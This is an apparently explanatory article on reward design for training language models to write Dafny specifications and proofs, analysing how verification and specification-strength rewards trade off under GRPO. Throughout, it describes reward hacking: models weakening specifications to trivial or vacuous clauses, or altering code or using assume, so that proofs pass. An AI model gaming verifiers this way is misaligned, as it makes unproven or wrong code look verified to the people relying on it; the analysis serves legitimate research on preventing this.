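# Balancing proof success against specification strength in rewards for machine-written verified code

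## How a model is rewarded for a specification and its proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The specification is a formal statement of preconditions, which restrict the inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which restrict the outputs it may then return. A tool called a verifier checks mechanically whether the program satisfies the specification. This work is slow for people. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to annotate 50 entry-level programs.

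Researchers have begun to train language models to write both the specification and the annotations that prove it. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, an automatic procedure scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, often has two parts. The first depends on whether the verifier accepts the result, and the second on specification strength, meaning how many wrong behaviours the specification rules out. A weaker specification is usually easier to prove, so the model can often raise the first part by lowering the second. Much of what it learns therefore depends on how its trainers combine the two.

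### One method and three specifications

Much of this training uses Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a piece of executable code is called a method. The method below returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. It is adapted from the running example in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

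```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
  ensures a.Length > 0 ==>
    exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := -1;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant i == 0 ==> m == -1
    invariant i > 0 ==> exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
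  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code between the braces loops over the array and keeps the largest value so far in `m`. Each `ensures` line is a postcondition. A `requires` line would be a precondition, but this version of Max does not need one. Each `ensures` or `requires` line is called a clause. The arrow `==>` means "implies". Dafny's guide, *Getting Started with Dafny*, explains that the author of a method may assume the preconditions and must establish the postconditions, while the caller must establish the preconditions and may then assume the postconditions.

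The `invariant` lines help with the proof, but they are not part of the specification and are not visible to callers. A verifier cannot run the loop on every possible array, so it needs a statement that stays true however many passes the loop has made. According to lecture material for Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* course, Dafny proves that a loop invariant holds when execution reaches the loop and that one pass through the loop body preserves it. When the loop in Max ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the last three invariants become the three postconditions.

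Now keep the code as it is and change the specification. A trivial one has a single clause:

```
ensures true
```

A weak one requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
```

The complete specification consists of the three `ensures` clauses in the listing. Given suitable invariants, the verifier correctly accepts all three specifications, because it checks that every run of the code, from any input the precondition admits, ends in an output that satisfies the postcondition. The largest element of an array is no smaller than any element, and `true` holds for any output. The verifier does not check whether some other output would also have satisfied the postcondition.

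In an experiment in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote weak, strong and correct postconditions in different attempts at the same method. Dafny verified the method body every time, and only separate tests of the postconditions exposed the incorrect ones.

The weakness matters when other code calls the method, because Dafny checks a caller using only the called method's specification and ignores its body. Dafny's guide gives the example of an absolute value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. If a caller passes in 3, Dafny cannot prove that it gets 3 back, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition. Similarly, when a caller uses Max with the weak specification, Dafny cannot prove that the returned number occurs in the array.

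### Soundness and completeness

Huang and colleagues, who build on a method of evaluation from Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, make the idea of strength exact with sets. Take a deterministic program $P$, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Write $[P]$ for the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is the program's output on input $x$, and $[S]$ for the set of pairs that the specification $S$ allows. A pair belongs to $[S]$ when

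$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, y).$$

The implication is needed because a postcondition applies only to inputs that the precondition accepts. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, for specifications of Java methods, that without the implication a correct postcondition would lose marks on inputs its precondition had excluded. But the implication also means that the specification allows every output on an excluded input, so the weak specification of Max allows the answer 99 for an empty array.

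With these two sets the definitions are short:

- A specification is sound if $[P] \subseteq [S]$: it allows everything the program does.
- A specification is complete if $[S] \subseteq [P]$: it allows nothing the program cannot do.

Verification establishes only soundness. The trivial specification of Max is sound but as incomplete as a specification can be. The weak specification is also sound, but it is incomplete in two ways, because its postcondition accepts any sufficiently large number and its precondition excludes empty arrays, which the code handles correctly. For the complete specification, the two sets are equal.

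The meanings of "soundness" and "completeness" vary between papers. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, uses the two terms the other way round, and *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls a postcondition unsound when it misses a constraint.

Both definitions compare the specification with the program, and the program may be wrong. If Max had a bug that made it skip the last element, a sound and complete specification would describe the buggy behavior. Problems with several right answers raise a subtler difficulty. Lahiri's running example is a method that returns the elements two lists have in common, where both [4,5] and [5,4] are acceptable. A particular program returns only one of these, so a specification that sensibly allows either order counts as incomplete relative to that program. Huang and colleagues consider only deterministic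 methods, which makes the sets well defined, but what the code does can still differ from what people wanted it to do.

### Two ways to score strength

Huang and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether a specification exactly matches a program's behaviour. Training therefore has to rely on a substitute, and two are in use.

Yan and colleagues compare the generated specification with a reference specification, an existing one for the same program. They ask Dafny to prove two implications, where GEN stands for the generated specification and REF for the reference:

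$$\mathrm{REF}_{pre} \Rightarrow \mathrm{GEN}_{pre}$$

$$\mathrm{REF}_{pre} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{GEN}_{post} \Rightarrow \mathrm{REF}_{post})$$

The precondition check tests whether the generated specification admits every input the reference admits. The postcondition check tests whether, on those inputs, the generated guarantee is at least as strong as the reference's. Suppose the reference for Max is the weak specification and the model writes the complete one. Both checks succeed because the complete specification has no precondition, so it admits every array, and its third clause is the reference's only guarantee. If the roles are swapped, both checks fail because the weak specification excludes the empty array and allows 100 as the maximum of [3,1,4,1,5]. The share of outputs that pass is the spec superiority rate (SSR).

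Because this comparison is a proof, it covers all inputs and outputs at once. It is limited by the quality of the reference and by its yes-or-no verdict. Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, write their references, and a poor reference makes full credit easier to earn. Once a specification passes, improving it further earns nothing. Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference requires that a report of "found" be true but places no restriction on "not found". A model trained with the reference comparison added a requirement to report a match in the first position. The resulting specification was provably stronger than the reference and earned full credit, although it still allowed "not found" when the match came later in the list.

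The verdict can also be too harsh. A specification that adds several useful clauses but lacks one of the reference's guarantees is neither stronger nor weaker than the reference, and it scores the same as `ensures true`. Dafny sometimes fails to prove a true implication, and then a specification that deserved credit gets none.

The other substitute is to count negative tests. A negative test pairs an input with an output the program should never give, and a strong specification rejects it. Huang and colleagues run the program on an input, record the real output, and have a language model propose wrong outputs that a carelessly written specification might accept. The score is the fraction of tests that the specification rejects. The results below come from applying four of their tests for Max to the three specifications above and to a fourth that lacks only the clause for empty arrays.

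| Input | Wrong output | Trivial | Weak | No empty-array clause | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 (the sum) | allows | allows | rejects | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | allows | allows | rejects | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | allows | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | allows | allows | allows | rejects |
| Score | | 0/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The number of negative tests rejected is a graded measure, so it can distinguish specifications that would get the same result from a comparison with a reference. In the search example, the reference rejects 2 of 8 negative tests, the version that covers only the first position rejects 5, and a specification that covers every position in both directions rejects all 8.

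The count gives up coverage. Completeness is a claim about every possible wrong output, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) explains that testing it amounts to searching for a single spurious output that the postcondition accepts. A finite set of tests may not contain that output. Without the last row of the table, the specification that lacks a clause for empty arrays would score full marks. The tests also inherit the program's mistakes, since the program supplies the outputs that count as right. In the form Huang and colleagues use in training, the clauses must also run as ordinary code, which excludes some legitimate ones, such as statements that range over infinitely many values.

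Neither measure of specification strength is reliable as a reward without the verifier. The clause `ensures false` implies any reference postcondition and rejects every negative test, so it gets the highest strength score. No terminating program can satisfy it, but only a proof attempt reveals this.

### From reward to learning

Yan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each task the model writes a group of $G$ answers (four in the main experiments of Yan and colleagues, eight in those of Huang and colleagues), and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage:

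$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Yan and colleagues' version limits how much a change in an answer's probability can count within one update, and can add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

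If a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, -1 and -1. Rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 produce exactly the same advantages. The absolute size of a reward therefore matters less than its rank and spacing within the group. If the answers' rewards differ only by a small bonus for specification strength, that bonus can affect learning as much as a large one would. If all four answers earn the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

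### Who chooses the specification

How much room a model has to trade strength for provability depends on the task.

In their experiments, Yan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues remove the specification and invariants from working programs and train a model to put them back. Because the code's behaviour is fixed, the model can only choose how much of it to describe. To prevent two shortcuts, Huang and colleagues give zero reward to an answer that alters the code or contains an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a fact as true without proof.

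Other systems start from a problem in ordinary language, and the model writes the specification and often the code as well. Here a weak specification can let wrong code pass verification. Asked for the largest element in an array of natural numbers, a model could return the sum instead. The sum is never smaller than any element, so the program satisfies the weak specification of Max and the verifier accepts it. Specifications are also judged differently. For existing code, a specification is stronger if it assumes less about the inputs. But a problem in words may state which inputs are valid, and Ye and colleagues mark a model's precondition as incomplete when it is just "True" and ignores the stated limits.

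In most work on language models and verification, according to Huang and colleagues, the specification is fixed in advance and the model supplies only what the proof still needs, so this work belongs to neither group. The model cannot weaken the specification, but some tasks have stronger specifications than others, and a scheme that rewards only acceptance gives the same reward for proving a weak one as for proving a strong one.

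### Why the two goals conflict

With `ensures true` as the postcondition for Max, Dafny only has to prove what it checks for every program, such as that the loop never reads outside the array and eventually stops. Proving that the result is no smaller than any element requires an invariant about the elements seen so far. Proving that the result occurs in the array requires another, and the case of the empty array requires one more. Each added `ensures` clause rules out more wrong outputs and gives the verifier more to prove. By contrast, an extra `requires` clause adds an assumption the proof can use and limits the guarantee to fewer inputs.

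The verifier accepts or rejects the program as a whole, so if it proves two clauses of a specification but not the third, it rejects the program. The third clause may be false of the code, or it may be true but unproven, because an invariant is missing or because Dafny's automatic reasoning cannot find the proof. Dafny's guide names the same two causes, a specification inconsistent with the code and a verifier that is not powerful enough, and warns that they can be difficult to tell apart. A reward that depends only on the verdict is the same in both cases, and deleting the clause turns either failure into a success. Models trained on acceptance alone do learn to write weak specifications.

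In a program with several methods, a stronger specification can also help verification, because the proof of a caller relies on the specifications of the methods it calls. A clause that makes one method harder to verify may be what its caller's proof needs. When Huang and colleagues rewarded specification strength, the verification rate (the share of outputs the verifier accepts) rose, and they attribute part of the rise to this effect. A program with a single method has no caller to benefit, so the incentive to write a weak specification should be strongest there.

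## What the weights imply: a calculation

A few lines of algebra can show, before anyone trains a model, which specifications earn the most under a given reward. The calculations here are the author's own and greatly simplified; formulas and figures taken from papers are cited by the paper's name. Let $s$ be specification strength, from 0 for a specification that rules out nothing to 1 for a complete one. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the verifier accepts the model's answer when the model aims for strength $s$, which falls as $s$ rises. The trainers choose $a$, the reward for passing verification, and $b$, the reward for full strength.

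### Sum, gate and product

A weighted sum pays for each term separately, so the expected reward is

$$a\,p(s) + b\,s.$$

If $p(s) = 1 - s$, the simplest falling curve, the expected reward is $a + (b-a)s$. This is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end. The best choice is $s = 1$ if $b$ exceeds $a$, where the specification is complete and no proof succeeds, and $s = 0$ if $a$ exceeds $b$, where every proof succeeds and the specification rules out nothing. If a trainer raises $b$ in small steps to strengthen specifications gradually, the optimum will still jump from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ as $b$ passes $a$.

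A gated reward pays for strength only if the answer has first passed verification. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the general form, in which one reward counts only when another reaches a threshold and is zero otherwise. They describe it as a way to place an easy reward behind a hard one. Strength without proof is certainly easy, since `ensures false` earns all of it. The expected reward is now

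$$p(s)\,(a + b\,s),$$

and with $p(s) = 1 - s$ it peaks at

$$s = \frac{b-a}{2b},$$

or at 0 once $a$ reaches $b$. Huang and colleagues use a gate with $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.50$. They also pay 0.05 for an output that contains a readable program and 0.15 for one that compiles, stage weights they carried over from Yan and colleagues. An answer that compiles keeps this extra 0.20 whether or not its proof succeeds, so it does not move the optimum, which lies at $s = 0.2$ with a verification rate of 80%.

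That is a weak specification for a reward that nominally weights strength over verification by five to three. The optimum is this low because a failed proof forfeits both the verification and the strength reward. The model also gains little by raising $s$ above 0. Excluding the 0.20, the expected reward is 0.30 at $s = 0$, 0.32 at the optimum and 0.275 at $s = 0.5$.

Setting $a = 0$ turns the gate into a pure product, $b\,p(s)\,s$. Its optimum is $s = 0.5$ whatever the value of $b$, and no gate with a positive $a$ has a higher optimum on this curve. However, the product gives a verified but empty specification the same zero reward as a failed proof, so a model that can prove very little at the start gets hardly any guidance. Huang and colleagues justify their rewards for the earlier stages as coarse guidance towards verification early in training.

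### The shape of the frontier

The straight line $p = 1 - s$ was a simplification. On a plot with strength on one axis and the chance of proof on the other, the curve $p(s)$ is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler, tilted according to the ratio of $a$ to $b$, outwards across the plot to the last place where it touches the curve. If the frontier is concave, meaning that it bulges outwards, the ruler last touches it at a single point, and tilting the ruler a little moves that point a little. If the frontier sags inwards, the ruler always last touches it at one of the two ends.

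Researchers in optimisation have known this for decades. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that strictly positive weights always lead to a point on the frontier, but that each point on the frontier is guaranteed to be reachable with some choice of weights only under a convexity condition. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls the unreachable points "unsupported". If the whole frontier curves the opposite way from what convexity requires, a weighted sum finds only the extremes, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

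The next table gives the optimal strength for three curves, with the resulting chance of proof in brackets. The weights are $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ throughout, except that the product has no $a$.

| Chance of proof | Shape | Weighted sum | Gate | Pure product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1-s)^2$ | sags inwards | 1 (0%) | 0 (100%) | 0.33 (44%) |
| $1-s$ | straight | 1 (0%) | 0.20 (80%) | 0.50 (50%) |
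| $1-s^2$ | bulges outwards | 0.83 (31%) | 0.41 (83%) | 0.58 (67%) |

On the bulging curve, the first additions to a specification barely reduce provability. The weighted sum then behaves as its users presumably intend. Its optimum is at $s = b/(2a)$ until that reaches 1, and a trainer can pick any point on the frontier by choosing the ratio of the weights. On the sagging curve, the first additions reduce provability the most, and the same gate that earlier produced a modest specification now produces an empty one.

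For these curves, the gate's optimum is above zero exactly when the ratio $b/a$ exceeds the rate at which $p$ starts to fall. That rate is 2 for the sagging curve, 1 for the straight one and 0 for the bulging one. The ratio in Huang and colleagues' reward is 1.67. Whether that is large enough depends on the curve, which trainers do not know in advance and which surely differs from program to program.

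The sum has another weakness when a model varies its answers, as real models do. Suppose that on the sagging curve a model writes an empty specification half the time and a complete but unprovable one the other half. Its verification rate is 50% and its average strength is 0.5, but none of its outputs is both strong and proved. A second model that always aimed for $s = 0.5$ would have the same average strength but verify only 25% of the time. A weighted sum depends only on these two averages, so it gives the first model the higher reward. A gate would give the first model nothing for strength, and a product would give it nothing at all. A results table that lists verification rate and average strength can mislead readers in the same way, unless the strength average covers only verified outputs.

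### When a clause is worth keeping

A model does not turn a dial marked $s$. It writes clauses, and the practical question is whether to include one that is hard to prove. Compare a weak specification that always verifies with a stronger one that adds the hard clause and verifies with probability $q$. Under a gated reward the strong version pays better on average only if

$$q > \frac{a + b\,s_{weak}}{a + b\,s_{strong}}.$$

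If the proof of the weak version can also fail, $q$ becomes the chance of proving the stronger version divided by the chance of proving the weak one. For the method Max, the weak specification rejected one of four negative tests, and the version that lacked only the empty-array clause rejected three, so their strengths are 0.25 and 0.75. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, the threshold for $q$ is $0.425/0.675$, or 0.63. A model that always proves the weak specification but proves the stronger one in only six attempts out of ten therefore earns more reward on average by submitting the weak one.

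The threshold rises as the clause adds less. Adding the clause for empty arrays, which takes the strength from 0.75 to that of the complete specification, raises the expected reward only if the chance of a successful proof is above $0.675/0.8$, or 0.84. A clause that none of the negative tests probes adds nothing to the measured strength, so its threshold is 1 and any risk of failure is a reason to drop it, even if a caller needs it. The thresholds change more abruptly when strength is measured by comparison with a reference specification, using the same weights. The clause that turns a failed comparison into a passed one is worth keeping at any chance above $0.3/0.8$, or 0.375, and every clause beyond it has a threshold of 1.

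For the step from 0.25 to 0.75 in specification strength, the other rewards have different thresholds for keeping the clause. A pure product favors keeping it when the chance of a proof is above 0.33, the ratio of the two strengths. For a weighted sum, the threshold is $1 - (b/a)(s_{strong} - s_{weak})$, which is only 0.17 here. If $b$ were a little larger, the weighted sum would favor keeping the clause even with no chance of a proof. A reward for verification alone never favors keeping it.

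Because the verifier accepts or rejects the whole program, small risks compound. Suppose there are ten possible clauses, each adding 0.1 to strength, and the model has an independent 90% chance of proving each one. Expected reward peaks at three clauses under the gate and nine under the product, and in both cases adding one more clause leaves it unchanged. The model proves all nine clauses only 39% of the time, compared with 73% for three.

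### One group of eight

GRPO uses the rewards within one group rather than these expected values. Suppose that for one task the model writes four weak specifications, all of which verify, and four strong ones, of which two verify. With Huang and colleagues' weights and the strengths used above, each weak answer receives $0.20 + 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.625$. Each strong answer receives 0.875 if it verifies and only 0.20 if it fails. The four strong answers average 0.54, below the 0.625 for the weak ones.

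The group's mean is 0.58 and its standard deviation is 0.24, which gives the second row of the table below. The other rows show the same eight answers scored under the other rewards.

| Reward | Weak, verified (4) | Strong, verified (2) | Strong, failed (2) | Average of the strong four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| Gate | +0.18 | +1.21 | −1.57 | −0.18 |
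| Pure product | −0.23 | +1.61 | −1.15 | +0.23 |
| Weighted sum | −0.43 | +1.71 | −0.85 | +0.43 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation. The training software of Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, uses the sample version, which shrinks every entry by about 6% in a group of eight and changes no sign.)

Under the gate, each strong answer that verified gets the largest positive advantage in the group, but strength is still discouraged on average because the strong answers that failed have larger negative advantages. The signs in the last column follow from the thresholds, since the strong specification verified half the time, which is below 0.63 but above 0.33 and 0.17.

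The effect of such a group on the model depends on which parts of an answer the update credits. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO in which every token of an attempt receives the attempt's advantage. The strong clause appears in all four strong answers, so the pushes on it add up to −0.72. Suppose the loop invariants that made two of the proofs succeed appear only in those two answers. The pushes on them then add up to +2.42, so the same update makes the strong clause a little less likely and the successful invariants a good deal more likely. If the model gets better at finding the invariants before it stops writing the clause, the chance of proof climbs past 0.63 and the total push on the clause becomes positive, but this calculation doesn't show which will happen first.

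### How standardisation changes the weights

Now suppose that all eight answers verify. Each reward equals $0.20 + a + b\,s_i$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{b\,s_i - b\,\bar{s}}{b\;\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{std}(s)},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the group's average strength. Both weights have vanished. A trainer who cuts $b$ from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves the update from this group unchanged. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, 0.0001 in Olaleye and colleagues' case, so only a minute $b$ would fade away.)

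The same cancellation is dangerous in a weighted sum without a gate. When all eight proofs fail and all eight answers compile, only the strength term differs between them. However small $b$ is, standardisation scales that difference to full size and pushes the model towards the strongest specification in the group, whether or not it is provable. The model therefore learns to write unprovable specifications from the hardest problems, where whole groups fail. A gate removes this push because failed answers get no reward for strength.

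In groups where some answers verify and some fail, $a$ and $b$ do matter, but so does the spread of each term. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in large groups the correlation between one reward term and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that term, $\sigma$ that of the total reward, and $X_i$ the term's covariance with the other terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, this is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$, and the term that varies more has more influence.

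This example uses a weighted sum with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, in a group where strengths have a standard deviation of 0.1. A yes-or-no verdict varies most when half the answers pass. The verification term then has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the strength term 0.05, and their correlations with the advantage are 0.95 and 0.32. When 98% pass, the verification term's standard deviation drops to 0.042 and the correlations become 0.64 and 0.77, so strength now has the higher correlation although the weights are the same. In practice stronger specifications fail more often, so the covariance is negative and lowers both correlations, but the shift towards strength still happens because the verdict varies less.

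Standardisation also affects how much weight each group gets relative to others. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards. A group with totals of 0 and 1 produces the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2. Here, pairing a failed proof with an empty but verified specification gives as strong a training signal as pairing it with a complete and verified one.

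This standardisation moves the clause threshold when provability varies between problems rather than between attempts. Suppose each group again has four weak verified answers and four strong ones, but the strong ones either all verify or all fail, depending on the problem. Choosing strength gains 0.25 on the first kind of problem and loses 0.425 on the second, which puts the threshold at 0.63. After standardisation, the strong answers get +1 on the first kind and −1 on the second, so the threshold becomes 0.5 for any $a$ and any positive $b$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a variant that Liu and colleagues also discuss, preserves the sizes of the gain and loss and so keeps the threshold at 0.63.

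### Groups that teach nothing

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are identical, the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, leaving only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the trainers use one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had answered either always or never correctly in 512 tries, and found that the drift penalty dominated the updates.

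This affects hard problems most. If 5% of a model's attempts at a problem verify, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time. If only 1% verify, all eight will fail 92% of the time. Some training set-ups go further and discard such groups. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that trains a model on Dafny problems, describes a filter that does this in DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. With a yes-or-no reward, the filter keeps only the problems on which some but not all answers verify.

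How much this harms training is less clear than the algebra. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct answer and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. But a weaker model fails every attempt in more groups anyway, so the correlation would appear even if those groups did no harm. Ma and colleagues offer better evidence because they changed the reward and held the rest of the set-up fixed. Their graded reward scores a failed attempt by the weighted share of proof obligations it discharges, which are the separate facts the verifier has to establish. When models wrote code and proof together for DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the graded reward led to 93.5% of held-out problems being solved, against 71.0% for a reward of 1 or 0. On the easier task of repairing annotations, the difference was much smaller,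 at 76.7% against 75.2%. These results fit the zero-advantage explanation, though the graded reward also contained penalties and a completion bonus that the binary one lacked.

A problem that earns no reward in training may still be within the model's reach. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems, using groups of eight attempts. Of 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one run, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 tries. Performance also improved on a separate set of problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable, at about a third of the speed seen on the learnable ones.

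All this assumes that the specification is fixed. If the model writes its own, a problem it cannot solve under a strong specification can still produce a training signal. Suppose seven attempts at a strong specification fail and earn 0.20 each. The eighth uses the postcondition `m >= -1`, which Max always satisfies and which rejects none of the four negative tests, so it verifies and earns 0.50. Its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and would be the same for any positive $a$ because the other seven rewards are equal. Training then reinforces the weaker specification.

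Huang and colleagues describe a similar case as a local optimum: an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. They give zero to answers with `ensures true` or `requires false`, so these score below a failed attempt that compiles. As they describe it, the rule targets vacuous annotations, so it may not catch a postcondition like `m >= -1`, which is not quite vacuous. Ma and colleagues can order the cases more strictly because they supply the specification and compare it with the one in the answer. In their scheme, a partial proof that leaves the specification unchanged scores between 0 and 1, and an answer that verifies only because it altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. They also count the obligations in advance, so a model cannot raise the share it proves by adding easy ones. If a model writes the specification from scratch, a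 reward based only on the share of obligations proved would encourage it to choose trivial ones.

Partial credit for compiling has a more limited effect. If one answer in an otherwise failing group compiles, it also gets +2.65, so the model quickly learns to write valid Dafny even when the credit is small. Once all eight compile, they all earn 0.20 and the group again provides no training signal. A small term can also dominate training in this way and do damage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses language-model agents that collapsed under a modest extra reward for prediction. The extra reward remained a small part of the total, but it produced advantages of 5 to 9 in size, which were possible because that training standardised over up to 200 steps at once.

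### A curve that moves and a strength that is only estimated

The calculations so far treat $p(s)$ as fixed, but training is meant to change it. As a model improves, the curve should bulge further outwards. If it goes from $1 - s$ to $1 - s^2$ and then to $1 - s^4$, the optimum under Huang and colleagues' gate moves from 0.20 to 0.41 to 0.57 with the weights unchanged. An optimum calculated at the start of training is therefore a poor estimate of the optimum at the end.

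The movement can also stall, because a model improves at proving strong specifications only if it keeps attempting them. Once strong answers make up 5% of its output, about two-thirds of the groups of eight contain none, and those groups provide no evidence about whether the strong version has become provable. If the model settles on a single weak specification that always verifies, all eight rewards are equal and the gate has no further effect at any value of $b$. Two runs with the same reward weights could plausibly end with specifications of very different strength, depending on whether the model first learned to prove hard clauses or to avoid them.

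The other simplification is that the reward contains the true $s$, when it actually contains an estimate whose errors are magnified by standardisation. Suppose all eight answers verify, seven reject nine of twelve negative tests and one rejects ten. The rewards differ by only 0.04, but the answer that rejects ten receives +2.65 after standardisation, more than any answer in the mixed group above. This is the strongest possible push, which is useful if the tenth test happened to probe something important but trains the model towards a quirk of the test set if it did not.

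*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the general case that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the reward was learned and noisy, but made little difference with exact yes-or-no rewards in mathematics. A Dafny verdict is also an exact yes-or-no reward. A score from a dozen negative tests is exactly repeatable, but it only estimates specification strength, and it is the only remaining training signal in groups where every answer verifies.

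## Experiments that measure strength against a reference specification

The calculation predicts that a model rewarded only for verification will write weak specifications. Yan and colleagues tested this in Re:Form by training the same models on the same Dafny programs with and without a reward for specification strength. They released the paper in July 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

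### Models, data and rewards

The experiments use five sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (0.5B to 14B below). Each model receives a program stripped of its annotations and rewrites the whole program with annotations restored, without first reasoning in words.

Most of the roughly 20,000 programs were originally in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into Dafny and wrote their specifications, with up to ten rounds of repair. The collection includes only programs that the verifier accepted. Yan and colleagues used 3,000 programs (5,000 according to an appendix) for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the reference answers. They used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning and 512 for evaluation. Before fine-tuning, no Qwen model passed the verifier on more than 4% of the 512 evaluation programs.

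The reward has up to three terms. The model earns the syntax reward when its program compiles, the verification reward when Dafny verifies the program, and the subset reward when its specification passes both implications against the reference. The verification-only setting uses just the syntax and verification rewards, and a second setting adds the subset reward. The regularised setting uses all three, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model (coefficient 0.01) and an entropy bonus that encourages the model to keep its choices random (coefficient 0.02).

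The paper does not give the size of each of the three rewards. Huang and colleagues took stage weights of 0.05 and 0.15 from this work, but these do not determine the ratio between verification and strength, on which the calculation depended. The paper also does not state outright whether an unproved specification can earn the subset reward. One of its charts sorts outputs into four grades, with "Verified with Superior Specification" at the top, so the SSR probably counts only verified outputs. The shares below assume that it does.

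### The price of strength at each model size

These are the results on the 512 held-out programs, in percent. The last column is the author's own calculation of the points of verification rate lost per point of SSR gained when the subset reward is added.

| Size | Fine-tuned: verified | Fine-tuned: SSR | Verification-only: verified | Verification-only: SSR | Subset reward: verified | Subset reward: SSR | Lost per point gained |
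|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 | 18.0 | 92.8 | 20.7 | 65.8 | 30.1 | 2.9 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 | 22.1 | 86.0 | 27.0 | 72.4 | 40.4 | 1.0 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 26.6 | 85.2 | 30.7 | 75.0 | 44.7 | 0.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 | 27.9 | 89.1 | 30.7 | 78.1 | 49.8 | 0.6 |
| 14B | 62.9 | 34.2 | 92.6 | 37.3 | 85.9 | 55.3 | 0.4 |

Adding the subset reward lowered the verification rate and raised the SSR at every size, but larger models lost less verification for each gain in SSR. The smallest model's "fine-tuned" entries are probably not its true starting point, because it began reinforcement learning from a distilled version, trained to imitate one of the larger fine-tuned models. Under the verification-only reward, it reached the highest verification rate in the table but the lowest SSR of any model trained with reinforcement learning, so evidently a model needs little skill to reach a high verification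 rate when it can choose what it proves.

Without the 0.5B row, the trade-off still shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4. If each rate comes from one answer per program, its standard error is one to two points, so 0.7 and 0.6 are indistinguishable. The gap between 1.5B and 14B is harder to attribute to chance, although the table gives single results with no spread over repeated runs.

One explanation is that a more capable model can include a hard clause and still find the proof, which is the outward bulge of the frontier described earlier. But GRPO could also produce part of the pattern by giving the larger model more feedback about strength from the same number of attempts. If each of the four answers in a group had the average chance of matching the reference, 37% of the 1.5B model's groups would contain no match at the start of training, against 19% of the 14B model's. The experiment can't separate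 the two explanations.

### How clauses disappear

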